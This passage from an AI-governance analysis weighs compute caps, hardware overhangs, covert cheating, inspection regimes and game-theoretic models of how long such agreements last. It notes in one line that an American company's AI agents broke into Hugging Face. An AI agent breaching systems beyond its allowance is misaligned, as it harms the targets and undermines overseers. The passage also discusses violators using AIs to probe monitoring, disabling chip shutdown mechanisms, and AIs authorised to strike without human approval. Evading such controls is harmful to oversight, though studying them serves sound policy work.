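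Each country would also keep a reserve of chips matching what it had before the deal, out of its rival's reach. Destroying the rest would leave both countries with roughly as much compute as they started with. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, lists this ability to undo the buildup as one of the plan's four principles.

The arrangement would not undo the progress in algorithms. Even if restrictions on research held g to 1.5 for ten years, better algorithms would make the reserve chips 58 times as effective as before the deal. The race would resume with the old number of chips but much better software.

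Davidson doubts that a country would detect a violation in time, destroy the data centers in time, or choose to destroy them at all. According to Astral Codex Ten, inspectors would start with good records, because every chip would sit in a data center that both sides audit. But the violator could use millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the monitoring. If an intelligence explosion took two weeks, three days of undetected cheating would use up about a fifth of the time to stop it. If it took less than a day, it would be over before anyone noticed. A late strike might also miss the model, because the violator could already have copied its weights and algorithms elsewhere.

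Davidson suggests building safeguards into AIs everywhere to stop them from looking for such weaknesses. He admits this is tricky, because engineers also have to look for weaknesses to fix them.

The violator could also prepare for the attack. It might secretly disable the shutdown mechanism in its chips, disrupt the rival's forces and fly in troops to protect the buildings. Davidson would ban countries from keeping any military presence near their data centers. If Europe also reached the frontier and put some of its data centers near the United States and the rest near China, the United States could not destroy them all without China's help, so China and Europe could break the deal together.

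Davidson's greatest concern is that a government able to destroy a violator's data centers would decide not to. Fear of retaliation deters countries from nuclear attack, but under Plan A it could also deter them from punishing a violation. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centers and lose its own in return, or it could keep its own and join the race. Davidson calculates that if both sides lost their data centers, China's compute would fall from about half of America's to a tenth, because its reserve would be so much smaller.

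Destroying the data centers wouldn't be enough either, because a country with advanced robots and working chip factories could quickly replace them. The rival would have to destroy the robots and factories too, which by 2040 might mean destroying most of the physical economy. Davidson notes that Nvidia has already successfully lobbied the American government to remove export controls on its chips, and expects the pressure against destroying an economy to be far greater. The threat would therefore become less believable as the overhang grew.

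As one remedy, he considers letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centers without human approval. A violator could no longer count on its rival hesitating, but a false alarm could ruin both countries. If the system had a 1 percent chance of a false alarm each year, the chance of at least one over ten years would be nearly 10 percent.

Other critics doubt that governments would ever build such an arrangement. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Canada and Mongolia are sovereign countries with their own interests, and that making infrastructure vulnerable does not necessarily make a deal stable. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes someone who doubts that Canadian voters would accept thousands of Chinese data centers put there because Canada is easy to attack. Mowshowitz himself does not expect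 getting their consent to be especially hard if the economics work out.

### Limiting the chips instead

Davidson currently leans towards doing the opposite of Plan A, at least at first. Governments would stop building AI chips and chip factories and let capability rise slowly through better software. There would be much less hardware to fuel a race if the deal failed, and developers could pause more easily along the way.

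Safety would suffer because developers would have to rely on more efficient designs that may be harder to interpret. Davidson replies that people will eventually have to learn to align such designs or permanently ban them. Software can also leak to covert projects. Governments could limit the damage by guarding software better and favoring algorithms that work well only on very large clusters or particular chips that a covert project would not have.

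He is unsure which approach is safer, but points out that limiting chips is much easier to reverse. If slow progress through software turned out to be dangerous, governments could build more chips, although this would take time. If they had instead spent ten years building chips and then found they could not verify the deal, they would have to destroy equipment on which much of the economy depended. This seems a good reason to limit chips first, especially since nobody has yet tested the arrangement for destroying compute.

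Another commenter on Davidson's critique would give chips even greater priority. He thinks today's language models learn deep new skills too slowly to start an intelligence explosion soon, but that they fund a huge buildup of hardware. If someone later discovers a better kind of AI, that hardware will already be available for it. If he is right, holding back today's models helps mainly by reducing spending on chips.

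One commenter in the AI Futures Project's discussion wants to go further and dismantle the supply chain. Governments would destroy many existing chips, the chip factories and their machines, and would disperse the engineers who know how to build them. He expects that rebuilding all this and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years, during which diplomats could revive a failed agreement. He also believes that most AI chips break after about five years of use, so a covert project would have trouble replacing them.

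One of Plan A's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried about covert projects. Limiting chips slows an open race, but it also makes a hidden cluster more valuable. In a world full of chips, a hidden cluster of 100,000 would give its owner little advantage. It would be a thousandth of the world's stock in the 2025 forecast for the end of 2027, which was the equivalent of 100 million H100s, and less than a ten-millionth after Plan A's growth. In a world that had destroyed its chips, the same cluster could be the largest anywhere, and its owner might need only a few more years to automate AI research.

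The hardwired pause, in which manufacturers make chips that can run models but not train them, falls somewhere in between. Developers could not switch those chips to training when the pause ended, so they would need to find old training chips or wait for new ones. But the factories would still exist and might be able to resume making training chips fairly quickly. Anyone who managed to train a model capable of doing AI research could also run huge numbers of copies of it on the inference chips, although testing the copies' ideas would still require training chips.

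### What happened after other pauses

Nobody has lifted a broad cap on AI training before, so the evidence has to come from other technologies. AI Impacts looked for cases in which an outside event stopped progress in a technology while an important input kept improving, and the technology then caught up rapidly. It searched several hundred graphs, drawn from a database with 135 entries and from 21 case studies, and found no good example.

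The land speed record is the closest example of rapid catch-up after a pause. The Second World War interrupted attempts to break the record in 1939, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Significant progress resumed only in 1963, when a jet-powered car broke the record. Speeds then rose very quickly for two years but did not quite reach the earlier trend before the surge ended. Few people had put much money into the record, so this is weak evidence about a technology that governments consider vital.

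Alcohol production did not obviously surge after the United States lifted Prohibition in 1933. Americans drank less afterward than before the ban, although AI Impacts could not find reliable data on production costs. Progress in optical cables did pause and then catch up rapidly, but a technical problem caused the pause. Engineers had to make three changes at once before the next generation would work.

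AI Impacts suggests several reasons why such jumps are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. American scientists paused research on recombinant DNA in 1974, then replaced the pause with strict guidelines, and the rules are still tighter than they were before the pause. Investors and skilled workers also leave a restricted industry, and demand for its inputs falls. AI is a major market for advanced chips, so a real halt would probably slow their improvement.

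These reasons apply best when a government relaxes a rule gradually, but a treaty can end in a day, with both sides already preparing to race. One reader replied to AI Impacts that AI may also differ from most technologies because it is held back by a lack of compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. Whether the price would keep falling depends partly on whether companies could still sell access to existing models, which would give them good reason to keep buying chips.

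A commenter on the forum version of *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* offered a military example. The Washington Naval Treaty limited the major navies' warships between the world wars, while aircraft kept improving. The treaty system ended in 1936, and by the commenter's count, US carrier strength grew more than eightfold during the war that followed. He counted a small escort carrier as 30 percent of a large one.

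The study's author looked into it and was not convinced, because the available figures on naval tonnage were too unreliable and the growth seemed to come from countries spending more because of the international situation. Another commenter similarly argued that the United States would not have had so many carriers without the war.

The naval case is therefore poor evidence that stored technology causes a jump by itself. It does show why a broken treaty might be more dangerous than an expired regulation, since the rivalry that ends a treaty can also make governments spend far more on what the treaty limited. History gives some reason to doubt that AI would catch up completely after a cap, but little reason to expect the catch-up to start slowly.

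### What a falling cap would leave behind

The size of the overhang depends on what the cap covers. The table extends the five-year example to stricter caps, on the assumption that restrictions on research halve the logarithmic rate of algorithmic progress and limits on chips hold the total constant. The last column compares the result with the pace before the cap, when each year frontier training compute quadrupled and better algorithms tripled its effect.

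| What the cap limits | Growth from chips | Growth from algorithms | Growth in effective compute | Equivalent progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs only | 58x | 243x | 14,000x | 3.8 years |
| Training runs and research | 58x | 16x | 900x | 2.7 years |
| Training runs and chip supply | None | 243x | 243x | 2.2 years |
| Training runs, research and chip supply | None | 16x | 16x | 1.1 years |

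Lowering the training limit every year does not reduce these figures. It keeps people from using better algorithms to train stronger models while the cap is in force, but the algorithms remain available when the cap breaks. A cap that falls on schedule can also hide the problem, because legal models look no more capable each year while the models someone could train illegally get much stronger.

The extra chips would also be much less useful under a falling cap than under Plan A, because nobody could use them to train larger, more readable models. Developers could still run more safety tests on existing models, but this may not require 58 times as many chips. The case for limiting chip production is therefore stronger under a falling cap than under Plan A.

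A breakdown of MIRI's much lower cap would probably unfold more slowly at first than a breakdown of Plan A. Plan A would leave expert-level AI in use, so a violator could start automating research immediately. Under MIRI's cap, developers might first have to train a model that could do the research. If that took several months, other governments would have some time to react. A cap adopted after such models existed would lose this advantage unless it also restricted their use.

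Once an intelligence explosion began, the extra chips would still make it faster. The AI Futures Project estimates that a 58-fold increase in compute would speed it up about 17 times, so an explosion that would have taken a year would take about three weeks. If the number of chips had stayed constant, hardware would not speed it up, though the stored algorithms still could.

The research restrictions and monitored facilities in MIRI's draft would deal with part of this. But companies could still sell existing models, so they might want many more chips to run them. If the agreement broke down, a government could quickly take over the facilities on its territory and combine their chips for training. Limits on the total number of chips, or on how many each country could hold, would reduce the number a government could seize.

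Governments would have to impose those limits early, before companies came to depend on the extra hardware. They could still allow inference-only chips if engineers found a design that was hard to repurpose for training. They could also stop replacing training chips that wore out, which would shrink the overhang without military strikes on data centers.

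## Who leads AI development when the cap breaks

A renewed race would be more dangerous if careless developers started it in the lead. Critics of caps expect this, because careful developers would have stopped while others cheated. Who leads depends on what each country still has when the agreement ends, and on who ends it.

### What each country would start with

Developers need chips above all, and most of the chips are in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 went there and about 10 percent went to China. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) likewise puts almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in the United States as of May 2025.

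Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the share that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025 lower, at just over 5 percent, but it excludes smuggled chips and the cloud computing they rent abroad. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by then, about a third of all the compute in the country. That implies a total of about 2 million, or a tenth of the roughly 20 million sold worldwide, which matches the 10 percent. Renting chips abroad is generally legal, as Epoch AI notes, but China could not rely on rented chips after a breakdown, because an American cloud company could cut off access the same day.

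Chinese chips are also less useful than their rated speed suggests. Epoch AI describes their software as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years.

How these shares could change during a cap depends on chip production. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main AI chip maker, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. By then Nvidia would have about 11 times as much usable high-speed memory and get nine times as much computation from each gigabyte. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, Epoch calculates, it would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output. China is therefore unlikely to close the gap during a short cap, though a ten-year cap might give its engineers time to solve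 problems they can't solve in two years.

New chips also need electricity. Huawei's AI data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of power and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Its computing capacity is 7 percent of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. Power could matter more late in a long cap. If American companies ran short of electricity while China kept building power stations, some of the American advantage in chips would be useless.

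The countries are much closer in model quality. Edwards and Emberson found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Epoch AI compares this to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag was about seven months on a test of furniture assembly, and it may be nearly twice as long on private tests, which developers can't prepare for, as on public ones. Many leading open models are Chinese, so the average lag is a rough guide to how far behind China is, although Chinese companies may have better models that they haven't released. Anthropic, which supports export controls on chips, also thinks that democracies have a substantial lead in compute but that Chinese labs are not far behind in model intelligence.

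Skilled staff are harder to count. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they might struggle more to keep their research teams together through a long halt. A team that had kept practicing on small legal training runs would restart faster than one whose members had moved to other work.

Governments that wanted to restart quickly could take over chips that were already running. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025 and frontier labs used less than half of them. The estimate assumes that newly sold chips take about three months to start working, so taking over installed chips would give a government a useful head start over buying new ones.

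### How long a lead lasts after the leader stops

Scher and colleagues at MIRI concede that their agreement would give up the American technological lead. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* shows why a lead might last longer than it seems. A follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, for instance from its published papers or its models' answers. When the leader stops, the follower has less left to learn from it as the gap narrows, and must close the last part mostly through its own research.

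Gan measures the raw lead as the number of months since the leader was where the follower is now. If u is the speed at which the follower learns from the leader divided by the speed of its own research, then

catch-up time / raw lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

With u at 3.9, the ratio is 2, so a six-month lead lasts twelve months after the leader stops. The follower would close the first half of the gap in just under four months and need another eight for the second half. If the follower gained as much from its own research as from the leader (u = 1), the same lead would last only 8.3 months.

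Nobody has measured u. Gan calculated the 3.9 from the twelve months, which was a judgment by the AI Futures Project. The same twelve months would have required a u of 15.8 if the raw lead had been four months instead of six, or 1.4 if it had been eight. The formula also assumes that learning is gradual, but a follower that stole the leader's weights would catch up at once.

A leader that only slows down stays ahead as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower could through its own research alone. With u at 3.9, that minimum speed is about a fifth of the leader's original speed. If the leader went any slower and both countries kept going, the follower would eventually overtake it.

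The leader could stay ahead and still lose much of its original lead. If it moved at half its original speed, the gap would shrink towards 37 percent of its starting size. If the leader then stopped, the follower would pass it in less than seven months.

Gan's full model, in which research speeds up as AI improves, gives an even lower threshold. At the same capability, the follower's research runs at 13 percent of the leader's full speed, and extra compute brings diminishing returns. The leader can therefore stay ahead with 0.86 percent of its compute in capability research, compared with the 50 percent it uses at full speed. If it used 0.5 percent, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months.

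The leader loses some of this time if both countries keep adding chips during a pause. A follower that started cheating on the first day would need 12 months to catch up, but one that started after a year would need 8.6 months, and one that started after two years would need 5.7. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months from the start, even if it was still six months behind. Limits on chip production would therefore help the leader keep its lead and slow the renewed race.

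### If the United States or China withdraws

A government that leaves the agreement openly gains little from surprise, because its rivals have time to respond. It can still prepare beforehand and choose a date that suits it. The best date depends on how the agreement has changed each country's share of the world's compute. In Plan A that change would be large, as the figures in Davidson's Forethought critique show.

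| | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute delivered since 2022 | 72% | 10% | 18% |
| Plan A in 2040, while the deal holds | 35% | 20% | 45% |
| Plan A's protected reserves | 80% | 8% | 12% |

If the United States withdrew from a cap that had kept each country's share of compute about where it is now, it would have seven times as much compute as China. Under Gan's assumption of diminishing returns, its research would be about 2.7 times as fast as China's. It would also have the best stored models, so it would probably win the race that followed.

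If the United States withdrew from Plan A in 2040, it would have less than twice as much compute as China, and its research would be only about 1.3 times as fast as China's. It would have no secret algorithms to extend that lead, because Plan A requires companies to publish their algorithms. China and everyone else would together have nearly twice as much compute as the United States, though it is unclear whether so many countries could combine their chips.

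If the two sides then destroyed each other's data centers and had to rely on their reserves, the American advantage would grow to ten to one, whichever side broke the deal. The threat of destruction should therefore deter China more than the United States.

China would gain little by openly leaving a cap soon after it began, because the United States could restart at once with far more chips. China is also, by Epoch's estimate, 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States, so it could be badly hurt if the cap broke down during a crisis over Taiwan.

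Waiting under Plan A would help China, since its share of compute would rise and it would catch up on algorithms. Davidson considers it very plausible that China would end up dominant if the deal then failed, given its industrial strength. He fears this would produce a single global dictator. He still thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of dictatorship, but he wants a version that does more to preserve the current balance of power.

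Such a version might be hard to negotiate. Friedman argues that Plan A attracts Beijing by offering it algorithms and time to catch up, which are the terms most likely to make Washington refuse. A deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment. The two governments might more easily agree to freeze the number of chips than to let China's share grow, but a freeze would leave Beijing at a large disadvantage for as long as the cap lasted.

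### If a government cheats in secret

A covert project gains the most from surprise, because its rivals stay paused until they discover it. Plan A estimates that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's compute, and expects that an American one could divert a similar amount. There were 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, so 0.5 percent would be 80,000, about as many as in the Horinger data center.

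The estimate depends on inspectors finding nearly all the chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A expects inspectors to trace 98.5 percent of them. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo, similarly put about 99 percent of AI compute in large data centers that governments could declare.

A cap adopted now would probably start with more uncertainty than this because of smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 had reached China by the end of 2025, about 3.3 percent of all the AI compute sold by then. China might declare them under an agreement, but American inspectors could not locate them from sales records alone. The same chips would be only 0.33 percent of the roughly 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029 in the Plan A scenario. Epoch finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, so a fixed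 hidden stock would matter less over time unless the cap stopped chip production.

If a project of this size spent all its compute on research, it would have about 1.4 percent of what the United States would use for research at full speed with its present share of the world's chips. This is close to the follower in Gan's model, whose own research is worth what 1.7 percent of the leader's research compute would give. The follower passes the paused leader after 12 months because it also learns from the leader's existing work.

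Even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out a full 36-month pause, the leader still reaches AI that surpasses human scientists first, in month 39.6. The leader restarts with far more compute, and the follower advances slowly once it is ahead because it has nobody left to learn from. In this scenario, cheating is decisive only if the follower can exploit its temporary lead, for example with a cyberattack that disables the leader's data centers.

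A better-equipped cheat would be much more dangerous. The model's equations imply that a follower with as much compute as the leader could go from six months behind to the end point in about 20 months, while the leader was still paused. The danger therefore depends heavily on how many chips the project has hidden and what it can learn from others.

Plan A's openness about research would help a covert project. One of its authors estimates that if companies published all their training code and algorithms, covert projects could use about 38 percent of the world's AI progress. That share would fall to 24 percent if selected auditors passed on only filtered information, and to 7 percent under the strictest secrecy. But secrecy would also leave the wider world less informed. It would get 90 percent of the information that matters for safety decisions under full openness, 40 percent under the filtered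 system, and none under the strictest secrecy.

The same author estimates an overall chance of around 20 percent that a covert project overtakes Plan A or comes close enough to force the other countries to act. That is well below the 50 percent chance of the deal breaking down or degrading within ten years, but the author expects a covert project to have slightly worse results. The 20 percent is a personal judgment, and it would be too low for a cap whose inspectors had lost track of a few percent of the chips.

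### If the first developer is outside the agreement

A country that never joined could train large models legally and openly. Europe is the clearest example of a region with enough money to do so. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* expects European AI data centers to grow from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 by 2031. France would have 37 percent of the 2031 capacity, nearly four times the total for all of Europe at the end of 2026. The forecast assumes that companies and governments complete most of their announced projects, which may be optimistic.

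An outsider could start from an open model and be only a few months behind the members' frozen frontier. The members could refuse to sell it more chips, and the chips it already had would gradually wear out. This would work less well against Europe, which could withhold ASML's chipmaking machines in return.

The outsider would gain as long as the members kept to the cap. If the outsider got close to the frontier, the members would probably restart their own programs, and the United States would benefit most because it has more chips. American companies also own many data centers in other countries and could stop serving a government that was trying to overtake them.

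Small groups become a threat later, once the compute needed for dangerous training falls below the enforcement floor. They are far behind for now. The largest successful training run spread across many sites was only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. The article also cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers.

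Algorithmic progress would reduce both obstacles. A run at 0.1 percent of today's frontier scale could produce today's frontier capability 6.3 years from now if g is 3, or 3.9 years from now if g is 6. After five years at a g of 3, reaching that capability would take between one in 2,400 and one in 4,900 of the world's devices. Organizing that many would still be difficult, but a criminal group with a large network of hacked computers might try.

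Antra, a contributor at Anima Labs who opposes a pause, expects the limit to fail sooner. In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, antra claims that a huge amount of untracked compute already exists, that regulation would spread more of it through the black market, and that governments could prevent new training for three or four years at most. Antra gives no data for these claims. The smuggling estimates show that a large black market is possible, though most of those chips probably went to companies, which have far more money than a small group.

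Small groups would lead only while governments kept to a cap that no longer worked. Any government with a large data center could use the same algorithms at thousands of times the scale, so the countries with the most chips would quickly overtake the small groups once development restarted. The main danger is that one of these groups builds something catastrophic before governments notice that they should have changed course.

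### Whether caps reward the least careful

The argument against caps is strongest when one country holds back and the other doesn't. Gan's model includes this case, since its follower is slower to learn about safety. The table gives the chance of catastrophe, including catastrophes that start with the follower, for several choices the leader might make while the follower races.

| What the leader does | Total chance of catastrophe | Part from the follower |
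|---|---|---|
| Races too | 80% | 13 points |
| Pauses for 12 months and works on safety | 29% | 10 points |
| Uses 5% of compute for capability research and 25% for safety | 41% | 31 points |
| Uses 0.85% for capability research and 25% for safety | 67% | 64 points |
| Slows down whenever its monthly risk reaches a limit | 97% | 47 points |

The leader stays ahead in every row, so in this model restraint does not let the careless country overtake it, though it can make that country more dangerous. If the follower is ignored, a monthly risk limit lowers the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent. But the limit slows the leader mostly at the end, when models are most capable, and gives the follower time to build equally dangerous ones. The leader does much better by pausing early and using the time for safety research.

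If finishing first does not let the leader stop the follower, the 12-month pause leaves a 94 percent chance of catastrophe, only slightly below the 99 percent chance in a race. So a careful country gains little from finishing first unless it can also stop the careless one or protect itself from it.

A cap that binds both countries avoids the problem as long as both comply. It can also protect careful companies from careless domestic competitors, since all of them must obey the same limit. An ordinary race rewards carelessness too, because a company that diverts effort to safety falls behind.

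When the cap breaks, the advantage of the country that broke it depends on how long it had been cheating. Inspectors can shorten that time by finding the violation early, and protected reserves can restore the earlier balance of chips, but neither removes the knowledge a country has gained. Davidson points out that after a breakdown of Plan A, China would keep the latest algorithms and most likely the latest chip technology. In Gan's simpler formula, doubling the speed at which the follower learns from the leader cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to about eight.

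It is also unclear which country is more careful. The article on antra's views cites Xi Jinping's statement that AI must be "secure and controllable" as evidence that China may take security more seriously than the United States. One speech is weak evidence, but an American company's agents did break into Hugging Face. A government that leaves a cap in order to race has shown that it will accept more risk or that it trusts its rival less, whatever its earlier record.

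The claim that caps reward the least careful is most convincing for covert projects and small groups, which can advance while everyone else waits. It is weak when one side withdraws openly, because the other can restart within weeks if its chips and staff are ready. Careful governments therefore have a reason to keep some research teams together and some large clusters in working order during the cap. But this readiness would also let them leave the agreement just as quickly, and their rivals will know that.

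## Whether a temporary cap can become a lasting agreement

If both countries stay ready to race, a cap lasts only as long as each prefers staying to leaving. Diplomats could use that time to negotiate a replacement that gives both sides better reasons to stay. Each country would know much more about the other's chips than it does today, but secret cheating would get easier every month if chips kept piling up.

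### What an interim cap would give negotiators

Governments joining a cap would have to declare their AI chips, and no complete list exists today. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located only 15 percent of the total in specific buildings. Of the 4.5 million chips not traced to a company, Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mix of small companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, so governments with inspectors and sales records should do better.

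Inspectors might have to do the main search for hidden chips only once. If they followed every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, the undeclared stock could not grow, and its chips would gradually wear out. After a few years of inspecting the other's data centers, each side would know how long a visit takes, which secrets it exposes and how the other government behaves in a dispute. Engineers would also have had time to build better monitoring equipment.

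A falling cap, strictly defined, limits only the size of a training run. A lasting agreement would also have to limit how many chips exist, set how quickly inspectors must be able to find a violation, and specify how the other side may respond to one. It could require both countries to do safety research, and it would need dates for reviewing the terms before they stopped working.

### Why each country would be tempted to cheat

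*Agreements Have a Clock* treats a pause as a game between a leader and a follower six months behind. Each country gives survival a value of 1 and full strategic control a value of 4. Its score is the chance of avoiding catastrophe multiplied by the value it can expect, minus any penalties. If both pause, for example, each gets half the control, faces a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and takes a 0.2 penalty for the delay, so it scores 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

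| Outcome | Risk of catastrophe | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10% | 2.5 each |
| One advances and the other never responds | 20% | 3.2 for the one that advances, 0.6 for the other |
| Both race | 40% | 1.0 each |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and score 1.0, although they could have had 2.5.

Monitoring changes this if inspectors find the cheating within the response window, the time a country has to answer a secret advance before it becomes decisive. The honest country then restarts its own program, because racing (1.0) is better for it than waiting (0.6), and the cheater also ends up with 1.0. A country considering cheating therefore chooses between a certain 2.5 if it complies and a gamble that yields 3.2 if it goes undetected or 1.0 if it is caught in time. Once the chance of being caught in time reaches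 32 percent, the expected value of cheating is no longer higher than that of complying.

Both countries also have to be willing to pay for the inspectors. Each gains 1.5 by avoiding the race and will not spend more than that on monitoring. Gan measures monitoring by how many times a month, on average, it would expose a continuing violation, and assumes that each country pays 27 times that number. An agreement can hold only if

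0.383 / response window in months ≤ findings per month ≤ 1.5 / 27

The 0.383 is the natural logarithm of 2.2 / 1.5, where 2.2 is how much successful cheating adds to the score from a race and 1.5 is how much cooperation adds. The two sides of the condition are equal when the window is 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, monitoring strong enough to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

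A cap with just enough monitoring to deter cheating would build trust slowly, however, because a country that cheated anyway would go undetected 68 percent of the time. Suppose one government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the other is cheating. If inspectors found nothing for the whole 12-month window, the government should lower that estimate only to about 15 percent. With monitoring that caught 90 percent of cheaters, a clean year would lower it to about 2 percent, but this would take six times as many inspections as deterrence does, far more than either country in the example would pay for.

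### How the response window shrinks

When the leader pauses, its response window is the time the follower needs to catch up minus the time the leader needs to restart. Gan assumes that the world's installed compute keeps doubling every six months, so the window shrinks during the pause and deterring a cheater takes more monitoring.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Findings per month needed | Score for cooperating, after paying for monitoring |
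|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Cooperation fails after month 18.9, when its score falls below racing's score of 1.0. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that date, but neither country would want to pay them. The next table shows how the date changes under different assumptions.

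| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Both countries do matched safety research | 25.5 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55% of the control in a race, not 50% | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never starts |

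If the cost is halved, cooperation holds for as long as the game applies, which is until month 31.8 of the planned 36-month pause. From then on, a cheater would not have time to catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

Under matched safety research, inspectors also check that the follower does as much safety research as the leader. In Gan's simulation, this lowers the risk with a 36-month pause by about a third. The same proportional cut in the game would reduce the 10 percent risk to 6.8 percent. Cooperation is then worth more, so both countries are less tempted to cheat and will pay more for inspectors. The benefit disappears if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27 percent.

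Near-equal rivals have less time because each can erase the other's lead quickly. A follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, so the agreement could start only if monitoring were cheaper. Halving the cost would be enough. If the two countries' models were equally good, any secret progress would put the cheater ahead at once, so an agreement could last only if a small lead were not decisive. If it took 12 months of full-speed progress to gain a decisive lead, cooperation would hold until month 12.4.

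A bigger American lead would not necessarily make an agreement last longer either. Export controls that cut China's research speed by a quarter would lengthen its catch-up time from 12 to 13.5 months. But they might convince China that it would lose a race. It would then gain less from cooperating honestly and be more tempted to cheat. Gan treats these effects separately, so the model does not show which would be larger.

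The dates illustrate how an agreement could fail and are not forecasts. The values of survival and control and the cost of monitoring are hypothetical and not based on evidence. The dates also depend heavily on the assumed risks. The game uses a 40 percent risk for a race, half the 80 percent in Gan's simulation. With the simulation's risks, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than answer a violation by racing, so its threat to race would not be credible. Cooperation could hold only from month 6.1, when safety research had made a race less deadly, until month 10.4. In a version where a race carries a 28 percent risk, cooperation would last about three days.

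The model predicts the direction of the change more reliably. In every variant where the countries start with some time to respond, they have less after two years. Doubling the length of the full-speed climb to superhuman AI research, from 18 to 36 months, moves the end date only from month 18.9 to 19.1.

The game leaves out several things that could make an agreement harder to keep. It counts only the resources spent on monitoring, although a government may worry more about letting a rival see inside its military data centers. It has no false alarms. Even when cooperation is possible, both countries might still race because each expects the other to. The game also leaves out renewal, which could make an agreement easier to keep, because governments that expected to keep renewing it would have more to lose by cheating.

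### If the cap also limits chips

In the model, cooperation eventually fails because compute grows, so a cap that also stopped the number of chips from growing should delay that failure or even prevent it. *Agreements Have a Clock* reports only what happens if compute grows faster. If it doubles every three months, cooperation fails after month 10.9.

Even if the number of chips stayed constant, better algorithms would keep shortening the time a cheater needs to catch up. Under a cap that did not restrict research, a cheater could use every improvement published since the pause began. The table is a rough extension of Gan's equations. It assumes that better algorithms help a cheater as much as extra chips would, that algorithms improve threefold a year (g = 3), and that the follower still starts 12 months from catching up.

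| What grows during the cap | Time for a cheater's effective compute to double | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and algorithms | 3.3 months | About 12 |
| Chips only (Gan's example) | 6 months | 18.9 |
| Algorithms only | 7.6 months | About 23 |
| Algorithms only, with research restrictions that halve the logarithmic rate | 15 months | About 42 |
| Neither | Never | No end date |

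An agreement that limited only chips would last roughly twice as long as one that restricted neither chips nor research. Adding research restrictions would nearly double its life again. Gan's six-month doubling is faster than the 2.25-fold yearly growth in the 2025 forecast used earlier for the overhang. At that slower rate, an agreement in which only the number of chips grew would last about 30 months.

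Production limits are probably among the easier terms to check. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and that TSMC dominates the packaging that joins this memory to the processors. If inspectors could not track a factory's chips, governments could halt its production. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposed agreements and list caps on chip production in only two, one of them MIRI's draft.

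Such a limit could cost more than the extra time is worth, because both countries would give up revenue from selling and running more AI. In the example with a 12-month window, an additional pausing cost of 0.25, or a sixth of what each country gains by cooperating, would be enough to stop the agreement from starting. Governments would therefore need a limit that slowed the growth of compute considerably without costing their companies too much.

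### What inspectors can do in 2026

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into guarding declared chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They expect the first two, but not the third, to remain feasible as violations require less compute.

Inspectors and tamper-proof cameras can watch a declared data center, and sensors outside the chips can record its power use and network traffic. Another team can rerun part of a declared workload to see whether it gives the same result. If doubts remain, a government can cut the building's power. Sensors outside the chips are particularly useful in the near term because they might work on chips without built-in security, though nobody knows whether they can cover every case.

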